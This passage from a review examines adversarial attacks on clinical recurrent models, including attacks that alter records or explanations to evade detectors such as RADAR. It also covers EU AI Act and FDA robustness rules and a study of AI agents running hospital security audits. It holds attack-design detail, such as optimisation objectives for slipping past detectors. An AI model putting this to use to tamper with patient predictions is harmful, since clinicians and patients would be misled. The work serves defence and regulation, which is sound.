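$$\min_{\tilde X}\;\max\{Z_s(\tilde X)-Z_a(\tilde X),0\}+\lambda\|\tilde X-X\|_1+\mu\max\{s(\tilde X)-\tau,0\}.$$

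The last term penalizes any record that would trigger the alarm. RADAR's scores come from neural networks, so an attacker can compute the gradients by backpropagation. Until somebody runs this attack, the 90% figure describes attackers who don't know about the detector.

Watson and Al Moubayed's detector has the same limitation, and they leave an adapted attack to future work. The detector also depends on being trained on examples of the attack. The figures in the table come from a version trained on records altered by LAVA. A second version, trained only on genuine records, reached 66% at best on MIMIC-III and 53% on the Chinese data, where guessing would give about 50%. On chest X-rays, a detector trained on altered images was almost perfect against the attack used in training, but only 46% to 65% accurate against another.

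*ROAST* extends the group's earlier idea of training detectors on the patients who are hardest to attack. Elnawawy and colleagues state that their attacker doesn't know about the detector. Their test on mortality data is also easier than it looks, because the altered pacemaker rates lay between 150 and 200 beats per minute and the highest rate in the original data was 130. A simple rule that rejects anything above 130 would have caught every altered value with no false alarms on those data.

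They also set the detectors' thresholds so that half of the training data counted as abnormal. This suits training sets in which half the examples are altered. But the comparison detectors were trained only on clean data, so this setting made them flag about half of that data as abnormal. That makes it hard to judge how many false alarms a properly tuned detector would raise.

### Attacks on the explanation

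An attacker can also change the explanation for a prediction without changing the prediction itself. A doctor might then see the correct risk of death but look for its cause in the wrong organ. Razmi and colleagues did this to RETAIN, a model that scores how much each measurement contributes to its prediction. They trained it on the MIMIC-III series prepared by Sun and colleagues, where it reached an AUC of 0.92.

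Their attack looks for a record that solves

$$\min_{\tilde X}\;\alpha\|\Phi(\tilde X)-\omega^\dagger\|+\gamma\|\tilde X-X\|_1+\beta\max\{Z_a(\tilde X)-Z_s(\tilde X),0\}.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the model's explanation and $\omega^\dagger$ is the explanation the attacker wants, for example that of another patient. The second term keeps the changes few and small, and the third penalizes a flipped label. RETAIN computes its explanation and its prediction from the same weights, so changing one tends to disturb the other. Whenever the label flips, the attack halves $\alpha$ and doubles $\beta$ until the original label returns.

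The first version of the attack often left records close to the decision boundary, where a detector might notice their unusual scores. Razmi and colleagues therefore made a second version that keeps the original label ahead by a margin of 0.8. As in the earlier attacks on predictions, the changes were concentrated in the most recent hours.

RADAR detected 100% of conventional adversarial examples against this model but far fewer of the new ones, even though the new attack didn't use RADAR's scores. The exact rates appear only in plots. A likely reason for the difference is that RADAR relies mainly on the uncertainty that remains after an attack on the label, and the new attack didn't change the label.

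As a defence, Razmi and colleagues passed each record through an autoencoder with RADAR's design and took the explanation from the rebuilt version. They compared this with SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the record 50 times and averages the explanations. On 100 records, the autoencoder brought the explanations closer to the originals by all three measures. They argue that the attack makes a few sharp changes, which an autoencoder can smooth out using the surrounding values.

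Denoising seems to help less when the attack targets the prediction. In the RADAR experiments, classifying the rebuilt record improved accuracy under attack by a little over 10%, while adding the detector and its reversal rule improved it by more than 60%.

Razmi and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knows about the autoencoder and searches for changes that survive it. They also don't report how the autoencoder affects prediction accuracy on clean records. This matters because real emergencies can also look like a few sharp changes. If a patient's potassium suddenly rises in the last hour, an autoencoder that has learned to smooth out isolated jumps may remove the value the doctor most needs. A developer could check this by running the records of patients who deteriorated suddenly through the autoencoder and measuring how much of each change remains.

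## Are recurrent models still used in care, and who requires them to be tested?

Researchers still build recurrent models for clinical data, and at least one such model has gone into routine hospital use. It is unclear how many hospitals use them today, because makers often don't disclose how their products work. From August 2028, EU law will require makers of many AI medical devices to take measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. In the United States, the FDA offers only advice. Neither the EU law nor the FDA's advice specifies how large a change a model must withstand, which attack a tester must use or what score counts as a pass.

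### Research and hospital use

Two studies from January 2026, both led by Aditya Kumar of the Hahn-Schickard research institute in Freiburg, show that recurrent networks remain a normal choice in research. In *Learning temporal embeddings from electronic health records of chronic kidney disease patients*, Kumar, Cypko and Amft (2026) compared an ordinary LSTM, an LSTM with attention and a version of T-LSTM that discounts the whole memory, using records of 3,932 people from MIMIC-IV. T-LSTM was best at telling the stages of kidney disease apart, with an accuracy of 0.74 against 0.63 for the ordinary LSTM. The networks predicted death in intensive care about equally well, with all AUCs between 0.88 and 0.90.

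The other study covers 3,382 kidney transplants at the Charité hospital in Berlin between 2000 and 2020. *Temporal Fusion Nexus* (Kumar, Rauch and colleagues, 2026) combines T-LSTM's split memory with a missingness mask like GRU-D's, and adds a language model that processes doctors' notes. An attacker could therefore change the measurements, the dates, the mask or the wording of a note.

Neither study includes an adversarial attack, but the transplant study has a related test. Randomly shuffling the timing of the data lowered the AUC from 0.96 to 0.71 for loss of the transplanted kidney and from 0.85 to 0.63 for rejection, so the model depends heavily on timing. The test doesn't show how small a date change could flip a prediction, though, because shuffling a whole history is a far bigger change than one wrong date.

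They also added noise to one clinical variable at a time and found that the noise affected only a few entries of the model's internal summary of the patient, which they count as robustness. But a change to one entry can still flip a prediction if the output layer gives that entry a large weight.

Both studies used stored records. The clearest example of a recurrent network in routine care is Sepsis Watch at Duke University Hospital. Its developers say it uses MGP-RNN, the network they tested on later emergency patients. Their accounts are several years old, so they don't show that the hospital still runs the same model in December 2026. Epic's sepsis model is much better documented, but it isn't recurrent.

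Outsiders can only guess what type of model some commercial products use, as Elnawawy and colleagues had to in their survey of devices. A hospital may have to ask the maker of its software whether the attacks on LSTMs are relevant to it.

### The move to transformers

Kumar and colleagues note that recurrent networks often lose information over long histories, which is the usual reason for moving away from them. Transformers such as BEHRT and Med-BERT are meant to avoid this problem, and are pretrained on very large numbers of records. A network pretrained this way that can then be used for many prediction tasks is often called an EHR foundation model. Kumar and colleagues still chose an LSTM for their laboratory values because they consider these transformers weak at handling numbers.

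Transformers need most of the same testing as recurrent models because they take in the same miscoded diagnoses, wrong dates and filled-in laboratory values as an LSTM. In the experiments described earlier, transformers were not reliably harder to attack through diagnosis codes, and the one tested on synthetic patients missed some dangerous vital signs.

Some tests would have to change, however:

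- A transformer has no forget gate to weaken the influence of early hours, so a tester should attack old visits as thoroughly as recent ones.
- Some models sort numbers into bins and give the network only the bin. If one bin covers sodium from 135 up to 138 mmol/L, a change from 135.0 to 137.9 has no effect at all, while a change from 137.9 to 138.0 replaces one input symbol with another. The sensible measure is then the number of changed symbols, as with diagnosis codes.
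- If many hospitals build on the same pretrained network, they may share its weaknesses. An attacker who can download that network already has most of the model's weights.

The tools for formal proof carry over least well, because verifiers such as POPQORN work by bounding recurrent steps.

### The EU's AI Act

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the AI Act turns some broad ethical principles into binding legal requirements for high-risk systems. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if the device needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. EU device law usually requires such an assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so a commercial mortality model would probably be high-risk.

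The requirements that matter here are in the European Commission's *Article 15*. A high-risk system must:

- reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout its life
- be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which would include the typing errors and missing tests of ordinary care
- resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance
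- include, "where appropriate", measures against poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

This duty is legally binding but leaves room for interpretation. A maker could argue that attacks on a hospital's internal mortality model are so unlikely that special measures aren't appropriate. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" also fits poorly, because the people with the best-documented motive for altering records are doctors and billing staff, who have permission to edit them. The separate clause on adversarial examples doesn't contain that phrase, so it may cover these staff, but a court or regulator would have to decide.

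Article 15 of the Act requires makers to declare a system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to also give the level of robustness and cybersecurity against which the maker tested and validated the system. But neither article specifies which attack to use or how large a change to test, so a hospital may not be able to compare two makers' robustness figures.

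None of this applies to medical devices yet. All of the Act's rules were originally due to apply by 2 August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, moved the date for high-risk AI in medical devices to 2 August 2028. One reason it gives is that technical standards were late.

Systems put on the market before that date are also exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. A mortality model that first goes on sale in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale unchanged for years without meeting Article 15. How long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether retraining a model on new patients counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they haven't changed, which could affect public hospitals.

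The requirements may also shrink. By 2 August 2027, the Commission has to specify where it will limit parts of the Act, including Article 15, because product law already gives equal or better protection. In December 2025 it had proposed making most of the Act inapplicable to medical devices, but Parliament and the member states rejected that in May 2026, according to *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, by the law firm Gleiss Lutz. A separate revision of the device rules is still under negotiation, and the Council of the EU reports that Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

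### What applies in the United States

A developer in the United States first has to determine whether its software is a medical device. FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, explains that a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some decision-support software from the definition. The exclusion is binding law, but the guidance is only FDA's interpretation of it. The law firm Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* describes the guidance as non-binding.

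Software can't qualify for the exclusion if it is meant to analyse a medical image or "a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system", according to the statutory wording reported in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). According to Katten's summary, software is likely to be exempt if it uses ordinary clinical information, offers options instead of commands, and explains its reasoning clearly enough for a clinician to evaluate.

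An LSTM that predicts death from 48 hours of vital signs would have difficulty meeting these conditions. Hourly heart rates from a bedside monitor look a lot like a pattern from a signal acquisition system, and the network's estimate comes with no explanation. RETAIN is more likely to meet them, since it uses diagnosis codes and shows how much each one contributed to its prediction. But an attacker can change RETAIN's explanation without changing its prediction, so the explanation a clinician checks could be false.

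Specialists disagree about whether software for time-critical decisions still counts as a device. The 2022 version of the guidance treated it as one, but the 2026 version no longer lists time-critical use as a criterion. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* concludes that more software can now escape regulation. The consultancy Hardian Health, in *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, calls a similar reading wrong because several examples in the new text still count time-critical use against an exemption. Hardian Health's reading looks safer for anyone building an alarm for deteriorating patients, because Katten also expects FDA to oversee software that issues time-critical directives.

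If the software is a connected device, Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires its maker to plan how to find and fix vulnerabilities, and to have processes that give reasonable assurance of security. The section was written with ordinary software flaws in mind and doesn't mention adversarial examples. FDA's guidance on device cybersecurity adds advice on security testing.

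FDA's main document on AI-enabled devices is a January 2025 draft, which Morrison Foerster (2025) describes as recommendations for design, maintenance and marketing submissions. The draft lists "model evasion", in which inputs are altered to deceive a model, as a threat that makers should consider. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027, so more detailed advice may follow.

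| Rule | Binding? | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, for medical devices from 2 August 2028 | Measures required "where appropriate" |
| Section 524B (US) | Yes, for connected devices | Not mentioned |
| FDA's cybersecurity guidance | No | Advice on security testing in general |
| FDA's draft on AI-enabled devices | No | Named as a threat to consider |

Software that qualifies for the US exclusion falls outside all three American entries in the table. Models that hospitals build for themselves are another difficult case. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, former FDA head Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He argues that these models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. Such a framework would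 cover systems like Sepsis Watch.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). The paper creates no requirements for now, but it could eventually affect foundation models that generate a patient's likely future record.

### Why a number alone wouldn't be enough

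Article 15 leaves the details of measurement to benchmarks and methods that the Commission is supposed to encourage. A standard that only required models to "withstand changes of 0.15" would be of little use, because the same number can mean very different things.

*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, July 2026) included a test that changed every value in a breast cancer data set by 0.15 in its original units. The smoothness of cell nuclei in that data set ranges from about 0.05 to 0.16, while their area ranges from about 140 to 2,500. A change of 0.15 is therefore larger than the whole range of smoothness but negligible for area. A logistic regression with an AUC above 0.99 lost almost all of that AUC in the test, but this is little evidence that it would fail on realistic data.

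The same study used intensive-care data from MIMIC-IV, with changes limited to 0.05 standard deviations. That is about one beat per minute for heart rate, which is a much more reasonable test. However, the attack also shifts the patient's age and sex by 0.05 standard deviations, even though sex cannot change by a small amount.

### AI agents as auditors

Eniolade wanted to know whether AI agents could carry out a security audit that most hospitals lack the staff for. Each agent received a trained model, patient data and written instructions, and had to write its own code for four tests:

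1. Alter each record with the fast gradient sign method and measure how far the AUC falls.
2. Try to work out from the model's outputs which patients were in its training data.
3. Compare predicted risks with actual outcomes.
4. Move a record in small steps towards one from the opposite class, and count the steps until the prediction flips.

Each test gives a score between 0 and 1, and the total is

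$$100\,(0.35\,s_1+0.25\,s_2+0.20\,s_3+0.20\,s_4).$$

A total of 80 or more is rated "production", 65 to 80 "conditional" and anything lower "not recommended". These weights and pass marks come from Eniolade's earlier work and have no legal force.

None of the models under audit was recurrent. The intensive-care versions used only eight values per patient, such as heart rate, temperature and age, with no time series:

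| Data | Model | Gradient attack | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Logistic regression | 0.004 | 56.84 | Not recommended |
| Breast cancer | Random forest | 0.521 | 71.21 | Conditional |
| Breast cancer | XGBoost, adversarially trained | 1.000 | 90.41 | Production |
| MIMIC-IV | Logistic regression | 0.767 | 55.60 | Not recommended |
| MIMIC-IV | Random forest | 0.324 | 59.60 | Not recommended |
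| MIMIC-IV | XGBoost, adversarially trained | 1.000 | 77.71 | Conditional |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed all 18 of their audits with scores close enough to the reference answers. GPT-4o completed 11. In five of its failures, the session ended before it saved a result. In another it submitted an empty file, and in the last it combined four correct scores into a wrong total. Each audit cost well under a dollar with Claude or GPT-4.1, and Claude took about 25 minutes for all six. All three models are behind the best available in December 2026, so GPT-4o's failures are a poor guide to what a hospital could expect from an agent now.

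But the task gave the agents no chance to discover unknown weaknesses, because they had step-by-step instructions. A perfect score meant only that they had reproduced Eniolade's results, along with any flaws in the method.

A model that scores zero against the gradient attack can still reach a total of 65 and a "conditional" verdict if it scores perfectly on everything else. On MIMIC-IV, the random forest was much easier to attack than logistic regression, yet it got the higher total because its risk estimates were better calibrated. A single total therefore hides how easily a model can be attacked, which is what a robustness test is supposed to show.

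XGBoost's perfect scores against the gradient attack are doubtful too. Decision trees have no useful gradients, so the attack took its directions from a separate logistic regression. Eniolade acknowledges that XGBoost may be robust, or that those directions may have been the wrong ones for attacking it. The test also used only 100 patients, so if about one in ten of the intensive-care patients died, its AUC is based on roughly ten deaths.

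An audit of an LSTM would avoid the problem with gradients, since backpropagation supplies them directly. An agent could probably run Sun and colleagues' attack from a written description as easily as it ran these tests. Someone would still have to write that description, specifying which values may change, by how much in clinical units, whether the software fills in missing values again after each change, and which changes should affect the prediction.
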